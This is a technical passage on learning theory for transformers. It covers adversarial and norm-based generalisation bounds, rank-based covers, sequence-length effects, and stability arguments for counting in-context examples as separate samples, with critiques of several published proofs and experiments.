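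### Attacks on the prompt

The adversarial version lets an attacker shift the inputs in a prompt, but not the labels, by a total Euclidean distance of at most $\tau$. The loss is the worst squared error that any such shift can cause. If the output is $K_x$-Lipschitz in the prompt, this loss is at most

$$\big(|f(P)-y_{\text{query}}|+K_x\tau\big)^2 .$$

The paper bounds the Rademacher complexity of this simpler surrogate loss. Compared with the clean case, the first term gains a factor

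$$\Phi=\frac{1}{1-\sqrt{d/n}-\tau/\sqrt n},$$

and the encoding term grows from $c\sqrt{d/T}$ to $c(\sqrt d+\tau)/\sqrt T$. A further factor, the slope of the surrogate loss, multiplies everything. The result requires $\tau<\sqrt n-\sqrt d$. On this basis the paper concludes that positional encoding makes models more vulnerable to attack.

One step of the proof is wrong as stated. Each adversarial loss function is at most the corresponding surrogate, but it doesn't follow that the adversarial loss has the smaller Rademacher complexity, as the proof requires. For example, the class of all functions with values 0 and 1 on the sample has complexity $1/2$. Every function in it is at most 1, yet the class containing only the constant function 1 has complexity zero. A weaker result still holds. The expected adversarial loss is at most the expected surrogate loss, so a bound on the surrogate's generalisation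 gap limits the adversarial test error in terms of the surrogate's training error.

The predicted effect is also tiny for the weakest attack in the experiments. With $d=5$ and $n=30$, $\Phi$ rises from 1.69 without an attack to 1.70 at $\tau=0.02$ and 1.86 at $\tau=0.3$.

### The experiments on positional encoding

The experiments use 309 training tasks with one prompt each, 9,991 validation tasks, $d=5$ and a one-layer model of width 1,024. Each run lasts 3,000 passes over the full training set. The comparison includes rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by a fixed angle for each position and has no trainable parameters. The mean gaps over six runs include these:

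| Examples per prompt | No encoding | Trainable encoding | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 1.50 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The gap is larger with the trainable encoding than with no encoding at every length tested. The difference stays between 0.10 and 0.16 from 12 examples upwards, with no clear trend, which is consistent with an additive term independent of $n$. The gap is also larger with the trainable encoding under attack, where it grows with the strength of the attack and shrinks with longer prompts.

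However, these models had barely learned the task. The labels have variance 1, so always predicting zero has a test error of 1. The test error is at least as large as the gap, so with 15 examples or fewer all three models did worse on average than predicting zero. Least squares would make no error on these noiseless prompts. With over a million weights and 309 prompts, $\sqrt{p/T}$ is about 58, so the bound is vacuous here too unless the other constants are very small.

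The design doesn't isolate trainability either. The experiment scales up the initial positional vectors by a factor of 25, to make them about as large as the embedded inputs. Adding such large random vectors to every token could harm a model trained on 309 prompts whether or not the vectors are trainable. Rotary encoding adds no such vectors, so a comparison with it can't separate the effect of trainability from the effect of size. A comparison with a fixed additive encoding of the same size could separate them.

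## Bounds from the size and rank of the weights

The parameter-counting bound of Bai and colleagues depends on the weight norms only through a logarithm, so halving every weight of a transformer barely changes it. In norm-based bounds, the norms multiply the whole expression and the number of weights appears at most inside a logarithm, so a very wide network can have a small bound if its weights are small enough. The covers used to prove these bounds approximate a weight vector by combining a few simple vectors.

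### Approximating a weight vector with a few pieces

Given a linear function $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|\le r$ and $N$ points of length at most $\rho$, the following procedure finds a vector $v$ whose predictions lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of $w$ at every point. It starts with $v=0$. Whenever the error at some point $x_i$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, it adds or subtracts $(\varepsilon/\rho^2)\,x_i$, with the sign that reduces the error. Each step lowers $\|w-v\|^2$ by at least $\varepsilon^2/\rho^2$. This squared distance starts at no more than $r^2$, so the procedure stops after at most $(r\rho/\varepsilon)^2$ steps.

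Each step chooses one of $N$ points and a sign. The procedure can therefore end at no more than $(2N+1)^{(r\rho/\varepsilon)^2}$ different vectors, and the metric entropy is at most

$$\Big(\frac{r\rho}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\log(2N+1).$$

Some of these vectors are longer than $r$, but replacing them with members of the class at most doubles the tolerance. Tong Zhang proved a bound of this form in 2002, with $\log(r\rho N/\varepsilon)$ as the logarithm, and Edelman and colleagues build their results for attention on it.

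With $r=\rho=1$, a million points and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the norm argument bounds the entropy by about 1,450, even for a vector with 10,000 weights, while the volume argument gives about 30,000. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the volume argument gives the smaller bound, about 53,000 compared with about 145,000 from the norm.

### Norms of a matrix

For matrices, the choice of norm makes a large difference. Take

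$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both columns have length 5. The table compares several norms of $W$ with those of the $64\times64$ identity matrix and a typical random $64\times64$ rotation.

| Norm | Meaning | $W$ | Identity | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector | 6.7 | 1 | 1 |
| $(2,\infty)$ | length of the longest column | 5 | 1 | 1 |
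| Frobenius | root of the sum of squared entries | 7.1 | 8 | 8 |
| $(2,1)$ | sum of the column lengths | 10 | 64 | 64 |
| $(1,1)$ | sum of the absolute entries | 12 | 64 | about 409 |

Some theorems apply these norms to the transpose, which swaps columns and rows. For $W$ the sum of the row lengths is 9.4.

The size of a cover for the map $x\mapsto Wx$ depends on the lengths of the rows of $W$, because each output coordinate is a linear function given by one row. Suppose row $i$ has length $r_i$ and we cover its output coordinate to within $\varepsilon_i$, where the $\varepsilon_i^2$ add up to $\varepsilon^2$. Up to logarithms, the total entropy is $\rho^2\sum_i r_i^2/\varepsilon_i^2$. This is smallest when $\varepsilon_i^2$ is proportional to $r_i$, which gives $\rho^2(\sum_i r_i)^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\sum_i r_i$ is a $(2,1)$ norm of $W$.

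If we know only that no row is longer than $r$, the same calculation gives $D^2r^2\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$. This is why Edelman and colleagues had a factor of $D^2$ in the 2021 version of their paper, where they bounded $(2,\infty)$ norms, but not in the 2022 version, where they bounded $(2,1)$ norms.

### One attention head

Edelman and colleagues first treat a general attention head, which allows score functions and token transformations other than the standard ones and ends with a fixed output function. They bound the head's entropy by the entropy of the score functions plus that of the token transformations, each at a suitably reduced tolerance.

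For a softmax head, let the tokens have length at most 1, let $V$ be the value matrix with spectral norm at most $r_V$, and let the output function have slope at most $K_\sigma$. If we replace $V$ by $V'$ and the scores $s_i$ by $s'_i$, the softmax inequality shows that the output moves by at most

$$K_\sigma\Big(2r_V\max_i|s_i-s'_i|+\max_i\|Vx_i-V'x_i\|\Big).$$

Both terms contain a maximum over tokens because a weighted average of errors cannot exceed the largest error. A sum over tokens would make the entropy grow in proportion to the sequence length, since the squared norms of unit-norm tokens add up to the number of tokens.

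It is therefore enough to cover two linear maps so that they are accurate at every token of every training sequence. The number of points is $N=T\times\text{sequence length}$, and Zhang's bound contains only its logarithm. This is where the logarithm of the sequence length comes from. If $a$ and $b$ limit the $(2,1)$ norms of the value matrix and of the combined query-key matrix, the entropy of the head is at most of order

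$$\frac{K_\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(a^{2/3}+(b\,r_V)^{2/3}\Big)^3\log(T\times\text{sequence length}),$$

up to other logarithms. The powers of $2/3$ come from dividing the tolerance between the two covers in the best way.

Entropy of the form $A/\varepsilon^2$ gives a bound of order $\sqrt{A/T}$ on the generalisation gap, with an extra factor of $\log T$ from chaining. With $10^6$ training sequences, going from $10^3$ to $10^6$ tokens per sequence raises the natural logarithm of the total token count from 20.7 to 27.6. The bound grows with the square root of this logarithm, so it increases by only about 15 per cent.

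However, the sequence length can also affect the bound through the weights. To place 90 per cent of its attention on one token when all others have equal scores, a head needs a score advantage of 9.1 among $10^3$ tokens and 16.0 among $10^6$. If token length is bounded, the query-key matrix has to grow in proportion to this advantage. When the query-key term dominates the gap bound, this growth alone widens the bound by about 76 per cent, much more than the explicit logarithm does. In the construction that Edelman and colleagues use for functions of a few chosen tokens, the norm of the query matrix also grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

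### Without a limit on the weights

The capacity of a head of width $D$ can grow with the sequence length if its weights can be arbitrarily large, even though the number of weights stays the same. Edelman and colleagues prove that, even at width 3, the pseudo-dimension of such heads, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions, is at least the logarithm of the sequence length, rounded down.

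Without a limit on the size of its weights, an attention head can produce every pattern of binary labels on some set of $m$ sequences of length $2^m$. In this construction, each position corresponds to one of the $2^m$ possible patterns. The tokens at each position have their own direction on a circle, which uses two coordinates, and a third coordinate stores the label that the position's pattern assigns to the sequence. With large enough weights, the head can attend to any single position and read out the stored label. But neighbouring directions are very close together, and the weights must grow roughly with the square of the sequence length to separate them, so a norm limit rules this out for long sequences.

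*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) shows that the VC dimension of a deep transformer is at most of order $Lp\log(p\times\text{sequence length})$, and gives a lower bound that differs only by a division by $L$ inside the logarithm. This is consistent with the bound of Bai and colleagues, which does not depend on the sequence length, because their bound assumes bounded weights and ignores output differences smaller than the tolerance. The VC dimension counts any change of sign, however small the change in the output.

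### Depth

For $L$ layers, Edelman and colleagues limit the spectral norm of every relevant matrix by $c_2$ and its $(2,1)$ norm by $c_{2,1}$. After each step they project every token onto the unit ball, as a simplified form of layer normalisation. The entropy is then at most of order

$$(c_2K_\sigma)^{O(L)}\,\frac{\rho^2r_w^2\,c_{2,1}^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log(D\times T\times\text{sequence length}),$$

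where $r_w$ limits the length of the final readout vector. Using several heads multiplies the entropy by a polynomial in $H$.

The first factor grows exponentially with depth because each layer can magnify the errors of the layers below. In parameter counting this magnification appears inside a logarithm, but here it multiplies the entropy directly because the tolerance enters as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

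Edelman and colleagues state that the exponential dependence is avoidable if all spectral norms and $K_\sigma$ are at most 1. The usual layer-by-layer estimate does not give this. If all tokens lie in the unit ball and move by at most $\eta$, the attention average moves by at most $(1+4b_2)\eta$, where $b_2$ is the spectral norm of the query-key matrix. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, multiply the same factor by the norms of the value and output matrices and the slope of the activation function. When all these norms, including $b_2$, and the slope equal 1, the factor is 5 per layer. The product over $L$ layers stays bounded only if the query-key norms shrink roughly like $1/L$ or the other norms are well below 1.

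In a 12-layer network, an error in the first layer passes through 11 more layers and can grow by a factor of $5^{11}$, or about 49 million. With every other factor set to one, a gap of 0.1 would require $(5^{11}/0.1)^2$, or about $2.4\times10^{17}$, training sequences. With its constants also set to one, the parameter-counting bound required $4.7\times10^8$ for 12 layers, 8 heads and width 64. The norm-based bound is therefore far weaker for deep networks with ordinary weights.

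### Removing the sequence length

Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove the logarithm of the sequence length by building the approximation from matrices that have a single nonzero entry, whereas Zhang's bound counts combinations of training points. There are only $D^2$ possible places for the nonzero entry.

The tool is *Maurey's sparsification lemma*. If a vector is a weighted average of pieces of length at most $b$, then some plain average of $s$ pieces, with repeats allowed, lies within $b/\sqrt s$ of it. If we draw $s$ pieces independently at random, with the weights as probabilities, the expected squared error of their plain average is at most $b^2/s$, so at least one possible draw has squared error at most $b^2/s$.

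A $D\times D$ matrix with $(1,1)$ norm at most $r$ is a weighted average of the zero matrix and matrices whose only nonzero entry is $r$ or $-r$. By the lemma, $(r\rho/\varepsilon)^2$ pieces approximate it to within $\varepsilon/\rho$ in Frobenius norm. This moves $Wx$ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every $x$ of length at most $\rho$, whether or not $x$ appears in the training data. The entropy is therefore at most

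$$\Big(\frac{r\rho}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\log(2D^2+1),$$

with no dependence on the number of sequences or their length.

Two further covers assume a limit on the inputs instead. If the absolute coordinates of every token add up to at most $\rho$, each token is a weighted average of vectors along the coordinate axes. An approximation of $W$ that is accurate on those $D$ axes is therefore accurate on every token. The entropy is again of order $(r\rho/\varepsilon)^2\log D$ when the $(2,1)$ norm of $W$ is at most $r$, and larger by a factor of $D$ when the limit is on the largest absolute column sum.

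For one layer, Trauger and Tewari need to cover only the query-key matrix. For the other weights, they bound sums of absolute values. The maximum over such a set occurs at a corner, where only one coordinate is nonzero, so the readout, output and value weights reduce to constant factors, leaving a single coordinate of the attention average. The Rademacher complexity is at most the product of those factors and a term of order $\sqrt{A/T}\,\log T+\sqrt{\log(2D)/T}$, where $A/\varepsilon^2$ is the entropy of the query-key map. For several layers, they use the new covers in the argument of Edelman and colleagues, so the bound still depends exponentially on depth.

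The $(1,1)$ limit can cost more than the logarithm it removes. Consider a single $64\times64$ matrix, with $10^6$ sequences of $10^3$ unit-length tokens. Leaving out constants and the common factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, the two estimates are:

| Matrix | Zhang-type cover, $(2,1)$ norm | Trauger and Tewari, $(1,1)$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 102,000 | 37,000 |
| Random rotation | 102,000 | 1,500,000 |

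Removing the logarithm improves the bound for the identity. For the rotation, whose entries are all of similar size, removing it makes the entropy about 15 times larger, and the sequences would need around $10^{150}$ tokens before the Zhang-type cover became larger. Limiting the inputs instead can multiply the entropy by as much as 64, because the absolute values of a unit-length token's coordinates in 64 dimensions can sum to as much as 8.

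Trauger and Tewari argue that norm-based bounds suit networks with far more weights than data, because stochastic gradient descent tends to keep norms small. The rotation's norms are too large for such bounds to beat the volume argument. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the volume argument gives an entropy of only about 12,500 for the rotation's 4,096 entries, while dividing the table's figures by $\varepsilon^2$ gives over 10 million in both columns. Norm-based covers give a smaller entropy than the volume argument only when the weights are small or a few large entries dominate.

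### Low-rank weights

A matrix of rank $k$ has fewer degrees of freedom than its number of entries suggests. Truong (2024), in *On Rank-Dependent Generalisation Error Bounds for Transformers*, covers such matrices through the decomposition $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have $k$ orthonormal columns each and $\Sigma$ contains the $k$ singular values. For a $D\times D$ matrix, each of $U$ and $V$ has $kD-k(k+1)/2$ degrees of freedom. Adding the $k$ singular values gives $k(2D-k)$ in total, so the entropy is at most

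$$k(2D-k)\log\frac{C\rho r}{\varepsilon},$$

where $r$ limits the spectral norm and $C$ is a universal constant.

In practical transformers the query-key matrix has low rank by design. If 8 heads share a width of 256, each head has width 32, and its query-key matrix has rank at most 32. The formula gives this matrix 15,360 degrees of freedom, compared with its 65,536 entries. The separate query and key matrices have 16,384 weights, which is 1,024 more than the formula gives, because many pairs of matrices have the same product. So a rank-based bound counts parameters but leaves out some of the redundancy.

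If all matrices in the class share one fixed $k$-dimensional column space, the entropy is at most $kD\log(1+2\rho r/\varepsilon)$. The first version of Truong's paper gave a bound of about $k\log(2\rho r\sqrt k/\varepsilon)$, without the factor $D$. That argument covered the set of possible outputs $Wx$, which fill a $k$-dimensional ball, but a cover of the function class has to approximate each $W$ at all inputs at once. For $k=1$ the class contains every linear function $x\mapsto\langle v,x\rangle$ with $\|v\|\le r$, and its entropy is of order $D\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when there are enough inputs.

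Truong also combines the rank-based cover with a norm-based cover and uses whichever is smaller at each tolerance. This replaces the factor $\log T$, which chaining had introduced into the one-layer bound, with $\log(1/\varepsilon_0)$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the tolerance below which the rank-based entropy is smaller. Below $\varepsilon_0$, the contributions to the chain shrink from level to level instead of staying equal, so their sum converges.

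Full-rank matrices also give this improvement, because they too have finitely many entries. Low rank only makes the switch happen at a larger $\varepsilon_0$. With width 64, all norm limits equal to 1 and $C=1$, the switch is near $\varepsilon_0=0.08$ for rank 4 and near $0.02$ for full rank, a factor of about four.

Trained weight matrices usually have full rank in floating-point arithmetic. Truong suggests keeping only the $k$ largest singular values, which changes $Wx$ by at most $\rho$ times the largest discarded singular value. The rank then depends on the accuracy required, and the bound is useful only if the singular values fall quickly. The spectrum-adaptive bounds of Sakai and Imaizumi also use the singular values of the trained weights.

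### Can norm-based covers give faster rates?

Li, Hu and colleagues aim for rates of order $1/T$ from both norm-based and rank-based covers. They use offset Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a penalty for large function values. For any tolerance $\delta$, it bounds the expected excess risk, apart from approximation error, by

$$\frac{M}{T}\big(1+\text{entropy at }\delta\big)+8\kappa\delta,$$

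where $M$ depends on the range of the loss and $\kappa$ is its slope.

Their norm-based theorem uses $(1,1)$ limits for $L$ layers and has a term $\log(\Gamma/\delta^2)$, where $\Gamma$ collects the norms and the magnification through the layers. This term takes one logarithm too many, because the optimisation in their proof gives $\Gamma/\delta^2$ for the entropy, which is already the logarithm of the covering number. With the mistaken term, choosing $\delta=1/T$ would give a bound of order $\log T/T$. With the correct entropy, the best $\delta$ and the bound are both of order $T^{-1/3}$. The corrected bound shrinks more slowly than the $\log T/\sqrt T$ that chaining gives for the same kind of entropy.

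The rank-based cover allows a fast rate because its entropy grows only logarithmically as $\delta$ shrinks. However, Li, Hu and colleagues take the cover from the first version of Truong's paper, so their result contains the sum of the ranks, multiplied by constants, with no factor for the width. Restoring that factor does not change the $\log T/T$ rate, but it makes the leading term proportional to the number of degrees of freedom.

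Their single-layer results also assume a bound on the spectral norm of the whole input matrix, which has one row per token. If all tokens are the same unit vector, this norm equals the square root of the sequence length. A bound on the largest token norm would be enough, because attention takes an average over tokens.

### Comparing the bounds

The table shows how the metric entropy depends on depth, width and sequence length when the norm limits stay fixed. The last two rows include the corrections above.

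| Bound | Architecture | Limit on the weights | Depth | Width | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | $L$ layers, ReLU attention | norm, inside a logarithm | $L^2$ | $HD^2+DD'$ | none |
| Edelman and colleagues, 2021 | one head | $(2,\infty)$ | – | $D^2$ | logarithmic |
| Edelman and colleagues, 2022 | one head | $(2,1)$ and spectral | – | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| Edelman and colleagues, 2022 | $L$ layers | $(2,1)$ and spectral | exponential | logarithmic | logarithmic |
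| Trauger and Tewari | $L$ layers | $(1,1)$ | exponential | logarithmic | none |
| Truong | one layer | rank $k$ and $(2,1)$ | – | logarithmic, then $kD$ at fine tolerances | none |
| Li, Hu and colleagues, norms | $L$ layers | $(1,1)$ | exponential | logarithmic | none |
| Li, Hu and colleagues, ranks | $L$ layers | rank $k$ and spectral | $L^2$ | $kD$ | none |

The rank-based bound for $L$ layers has the same $L^2$ as parameter counting, and for the same reason.

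### Trainable position vectors

All of these results assume that the number of weights does not grow with the sequence length. A table of trainable position vectors breaks this assumption because it has $D$ weights for every position. Edelman and colleagues note that the entropy can then grow linearly with the sequence length, even if every position vector has norm at most 1. Their theorems still apply to fixed position vectors, because these only change the inputs.

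Linear growth can occur. Suppose the token at position $i$ in sequence $i$ carries a mark, and the head attends to marked tokens. The output then depends almost entirely on the $i$-th position vector, which training can set separately for each $i$, so the head can fit arbitrary labels on as many sequences as there are positions. The covers of Trauger and Tewari cannot rule this out, because they cover the matrices that act on the tokens but not the table of position vectors.

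When the entropy is proportional to the sequence length, going from $10^3$ to $10^6$ tokens multiplies the bound on the gap by about 32 instead of 1.15. This dependence on length matters much less for short prompts. At width 64, a prompt with one token for each of 40 examples and one for the query needs 2,624 position weights, fewer than the 4,096 weights in a single $64\times64$ matrix.

### Applying the bounds to prompts

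The theorems cover independent sequences in general and do not involve tasks. To apply them to in-context learning, we again count each prompt, with its own task, as one sample. Inputs and labels must be bounded so that the tokens have bounded norm.

With one token per example, the sequence length is $n+1$. If the norm limits stay fixed, Edelman and colleagues' bound for $L$ layers depends on $n$ only through $\log(D\,T\,(n+1))$, so longer prompts never reduce it. At $D=64$ and $T=32$ million, raising $n$ from 40 to 4,000 increases the bound on the gap by about 9 per cent.

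The linear-attention model can be used to check the size of these bounds. Its output is the inner product of $\Gamma$ and one matrix $M$ computed from the whole prompt, so Zhang's bound is applied to only one point per prompt and the sequence length does not appear. Softmax attention does not allow this because it computes a separate score for each token.

In the earlier example with inputs on the unit sphere, $d=20$, $\|\Gamma\|_F\le90$ and 32 million tasks, again with the worst-case $\|M\|_F=1$, the norm-based entropy is at most about $146{,}000/\varepsilon^2$. The best single cover bounds the Rademacher complexity by 0.62, and the chaining formula bounds it by 2.1, although the complexity of this class cannot exceed 1. Both resulting bounds on the generalisation gap are vacuous. Parameter counting gave a complexity bound of 0.018, and the direct calculation 0.016. The direct calculation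 also uses only norms, so the norm-based entropy bounds are looser because they go through a cover.

A bound that does not depend on sequence length also does not guarantee good predictions on prompts longer than those in training. Li, Hu and colleagues present such bounds as support for using transformers on long sequences, but the bounds assume that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, including the same distribution of lengths. Bounds of this kind therefore do not cover the error in Zhang and colleagues' linear-attention model, which persists when the test prompts get longer but the training prompts do not.

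## Whether the examples inside one prompt count as separate samples

A prompt with $n$ examples yields $n$ predictions, because a transformer can predict each label from the examples before it. Nearly all the bounds so far count each of the $T$ prompts as one sample, which gives a rate of $1/\sqrt T$. If every prediction counted separately, the rate would be $1/\sqrt{nT}$, and with 40 examples per prompt the bound on the generalisation gap would be about six times smaller. This faster rate holds for new examples from the training tasks if the model satisfies a certain condition, but it does not hold in general for new tasks.

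### Variation between tasks and within them

Take the predictor that always outputs zero, on noiseless linear tasks with standard Gaussian $w$ and $x$ in $d=20$ dimensions. Its loss on one label is $y^2$, which has variance 920. Of this, 40 comes from the choice of task, because the expected loss on task $w$ is $\|w\|^2$ and tasks differ in $\|w\|$. The other 880 comes from the inputs. Averaging over $n$ labels in each of $T$ prompts divides only the second part by $n$:

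$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R)=\frac1T\Big(40+\frac{880}{n}\Big).$$

At $n=40$ the variance is $62/T$, so one prompt is worth about 15 independent predictions, and even an infinitely long prompt would be worth only 23. If the tasks stay fixed and we ask only about new examples from them, the between-task term $40/T$ disappears and all $n$ predictions in each prompt count as separate samples.

The same split works for any predictor. Let all risks average the loss over the $n$ positions. Then

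$$R(f)-\hat R(f)=\underbrace{\big[R(f)-R_{\text{multi}}(f)\big]}_{\text{task term}}+\underbrace{\big[R_{\text{multi}}(f)-\hat R(f)\big]}_{\text{example term}}.$$

The task term depends only on which $T$ tasks were drawn for training, so longer prompts cannot reduce it. It is zero for some predictors, such as least squares with more than $d+1$ examples, whose expected error on a linear task does not depend on $w$. But a uniform convergence bound must hold for every function in the class, including those that have memorised the training tasks.

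### The transformer as a learning algorithm

Even with the task fixed, the $n$ losses in a prompt are not independent, because example $i$ is an input to every later prediction. In *Transformers as Algorithms*, Li and colleagues control this dependence by treating the transformer as a learning algorithm $f$. Given a list of examples $S$, the transformer predicts with the function $x\mapsto f(S,x)$, and pretraining searches for a good $f$.

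Their condition is *error stability*, which they take from earlier work on learning algorithms. An algorithm is $K$-stable if replacing any one of $m$ examples changes its expected loss on a fresh query by at most $K/m$. (From here on, $K$ is this constant, not a slope.) Predicting the average of the labels is stable, but copying the most recent label is not, because replacing that one example can change the prediction completely, however large $m$ is.

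For a single task, let $X_i$ be the expected average loss over the whole prompt, given its first $i$ examples. Then $X_0$ is the true risk on the task and $X_n$ is the observed average loss. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and $B$. Revealing example $i$ changes the loss at its own position by at most $B$. By stability, it changes the expected loss at each later position $j$ by at most about $K/j$. Hence

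$$|X_i-X_{i-1}|\le\frac1n\Big(B+\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}\frac Kj\Big)\le\frac{B+K\log n}{n}.$$

The sequence $X_0,\dots,X_n$ is a *martingale*: given the past, the expected next value is the current one. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to martingales with bounded steps, and it gives

$$\Pr\big(|X_n-X_0|\ge s\big)\le2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,s^2}{2(B+K\log n)^2}\right).$$

Without stability, a single step could be as large as $B$, and longer prompts would not tighten the bound. With stability, averaging over $T$ independent prompts replaces $n$ in the exponent by $nT$, up to a constant.

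The factor $\log n$ can be avoided because only the earliest examples influence nearly all the predictions. Step $i$ is at most about $(B+K\log(n/i))/n$, and the squares of these steps sum to at most about $(B^2+2BK+2K^2)/n$. With $B=K=1$ and $n=40$, this replaces the factor $1+\log 40\approx4.7$ with $\sqrt5\approx2.2$.

### From one algorithm to the whole class

To cover the class, Li and colleagues measure the distance between two algorithms by their average difference in prediction on the worst sequence:

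$$\mathrm{dist}(f,f')=\sup_{S}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|f(S_{i-1},x_i)-f'(S_{i-1},x_i)\big|,$$

where $S_{i-1}$ contains the first $i-1$ examples. The supremum runs only over sequences that some training task can produce, so a narrower family of tasks gives smaller distances and a smaller cover.

Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the covering number in this distance, and suppose the loss lies in $[0,1]$ with slope at most $K_\ell$. A union bound over the cover gives, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

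$$R_{\text{multi}}(\hat f)-\inf_{f}R_{\text{multi}}(f)\le\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{4K_\ell\,\varepsilon+2(1+K\log n)\sqrt{\frac{\log(N(\varepsilon)/\delta)}{c\,nT}}\right\},$$

where $c$ is an absolute constant. With $p$ parameters the rate is $\sqrt{p/(nT)}$, up to logarithms and the factor $1+K\log n$. For the model of Garg and colleagues, with 9.5 million weights, 32 million tasks and 40 examples, $\sqrt{p/T}$ is 0.54 and $\sqrt{p/(nT)}$ is 0.086. If $K$ is large, though, the factor in front cancels the improvement.

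A version with the Dudley integral needs a stronger condition. Chaining requires the fluctuations of the difference between two algorithms to shrink in proportion to their distance. Closeness alone does give smaller steps in the martingale, but the steps then have size of order $\mathrm{dist}(f,f')$ rather than $\mathrm{dist}(f,f')/n$, and the benefit of long prompts is lost. *Pairwise stability* fills the gap. It requires that replacing one of $m$ examples changes the difference between the two expected losses by at most $K\,\mathrm{dist}(f,f')/m$. With $\Delta$ for the largest distance in the class, the bound becomes, up to constants,

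$$K_\ell\,\varepsilon+\frac{\max(K_\ell,1)+K\log n}{\sqrt{nT}}\left(\int_{\varepsilon}^{\Delta/2}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du+\max(\Delta,1)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\right)$$

for every $\varepsilon>0$, apart from a small logarithmic term. The stability theorem that Li and colleagues prove for transformers covers error stability but not the pairwise condition, so for transformers this second bound is conditional. Little depends on it for classes with a fixed number of parameters, where chaining saves only a logarithm.

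The entropy can also grow with $n$. Suppose the transformer chooses among $M$ learning procedures separately for each prompt length, perhaps a simple one for short prompts and a richer one for long prompts. There are $M^n$ combinations, so the entropy is $n\log M$. This growth cancels the gain from longer prompts, and the rate is $\sqrt{\log M/T}$.

### When a softmax transformer is stable

The stability theorem concerns $L$ layers of softmax attention without skip connections. All input tokens lie in the unit ball, the value and feedforward matrices never lengthen a vector, and every query-key matrix has spectral norm at most $\gamma/2$. Each example occupies two tokens, one for the input and one for the label, so a prompt with $m-1$ examples and a query has $2m-1$ tokens. If two such prompts $P$ and $P'$ differ in one example, then

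$$|f(P)-f(P')|\le\frac{2}{2m-1}\big((1+\gamma)e^{\gamma}\big)^L.$$

The attention scores lie between $-\gamma/2$ and $\gamma/2$, so no token receives more than $e^\gamma$ times an equal share of the attention. Changing one token therefore moves each of the others by only about $1/(2m-1)$ of the change. In the next layer all these small shifts act together. The total disturbance grows by a factor of at most $(1+\gamma)e^\gamma$ per layer, but the query's share of it remains of order $1/(2m-1)$. (The leading 2 should probably be a 4, since both tokens of an example can move by 2.)

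With the stated constant, $K=2K_\ell\big((1+\gamma)e^\gamma\big)^L$. At 12 layers, $\big((1+\gamma)e^\gamma\big)^L$ is about 10 for $\gamma=0.1$ and about $7\times10^8$ for $\gamma=1$. Li and colleagues consider the exponential dependence on depth tolerable because common versions of GPT-2 and BERT have only 12 to 48 layers. But even at 12 layers, with $K_\ell=B=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, $K$ is about 21, and a prompt needs around 50,000 examples before the bound improves on the one that counts the whole prompt as one sample. Using the sharper sum of squares lowers this to about 900. For $\gamma=1$, even the sharper version needs more than $10^{18}$ examples.

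The setting $\gamma=0.1$ is also unrealistic, because it keeps every attention weight within about 11 per cent of uniform. The transformer can then hardly weight one token more than another, so attention is of little use.

Linear attention does better. In the running example on the unit sphere, with $d=20$, $\Gamma=20I$ and clipped predictions, replacing one example moves the prediction by at most $40/m$ in the worst case and about $9/m$ on average over queries. The squared loss has slope at most 4, so $K$ is about $4 \times 9 = 36$. Since the loss can reach 4, stability starts to help at around 180 examples with the sharper sum and at over 6,000 with the factor $\log n$.

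The theorem also assumes that every token can attend to the whole prompt. In GPT-2, causal masking limits each token to itself and earlier tokens, so the first example gets a large share of the next few examples' attention. With uniform causal attention, a change in the first token moves token $i$ by $1/i$ after one layer and the last token by about $(\log m)/m$ after two. Each further layer can add another logarithmic factor, so strict $K/m$ stability fails for the first example.

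### Two ways to lose stability

Li and colleagues prove that some limit on the attention scores is necessary. In their example, one attention layer reads $m$ unit-length tokens. The first token equals the last, and all the others are orthogonal to it. The query-key matrix is $g$ times the identity. Shrinking or reversing the first token then changes the output at the last position by at least

$$\frac{1}{2+(m-2)e^{-g}}$$

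times the size of the change. Once $g$ reaches $\log(m-2)$, this fraction is at least one third, however long the prompt is. Growth of this order is also what a head needs to keep most of its attention on one token as the prompt gets longer. A head that can look up a single example in a long prompt therefore cannot satisfy the theorem with a fixed $\gamma$.

This may matter less than it seems, because error stability averages over queries, while the example uses a query identical to the token that changes. If a rule copies the label of the nearest example in the prompt, and the $m$ examples are spread evenly, replacing one of them affects only about $1/m$ of queries. The formal condition must hold for every list of examples, including badly spread ones, but typical prompts may be much more stable than the theorem can show.

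Stability also fails if the last token changes. Suppose half the earlier tokens equal a unit vector $v$, the other half equal $-v$, and the last token is zero. The attention output at the last position is then zero. Moving the last token to $\varepsilon v$, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1, shifts the output by at least $\varepsilon/5$ at any prompt length. This is harmless for regression, because the last token is the query and a useful prediction has to depend on it.

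### Tests with altered prompts

Li and colleagues tested stability in GPT-2-type transformers trained on one of four function families: linear functions, linear functions with three nonzero coefficients, decision trees of depth 4, or two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units, all with 20-dimensional inputs. They replaced the first example in the prompt with a new input paired with the negative of its correct label and measured the increase in risk. For all four families, the increase shrank noticeably once the prompt was long enough. The tests do not establish a $1/m$ decay, and Li and colleagues say that doing so would require longer prompts.

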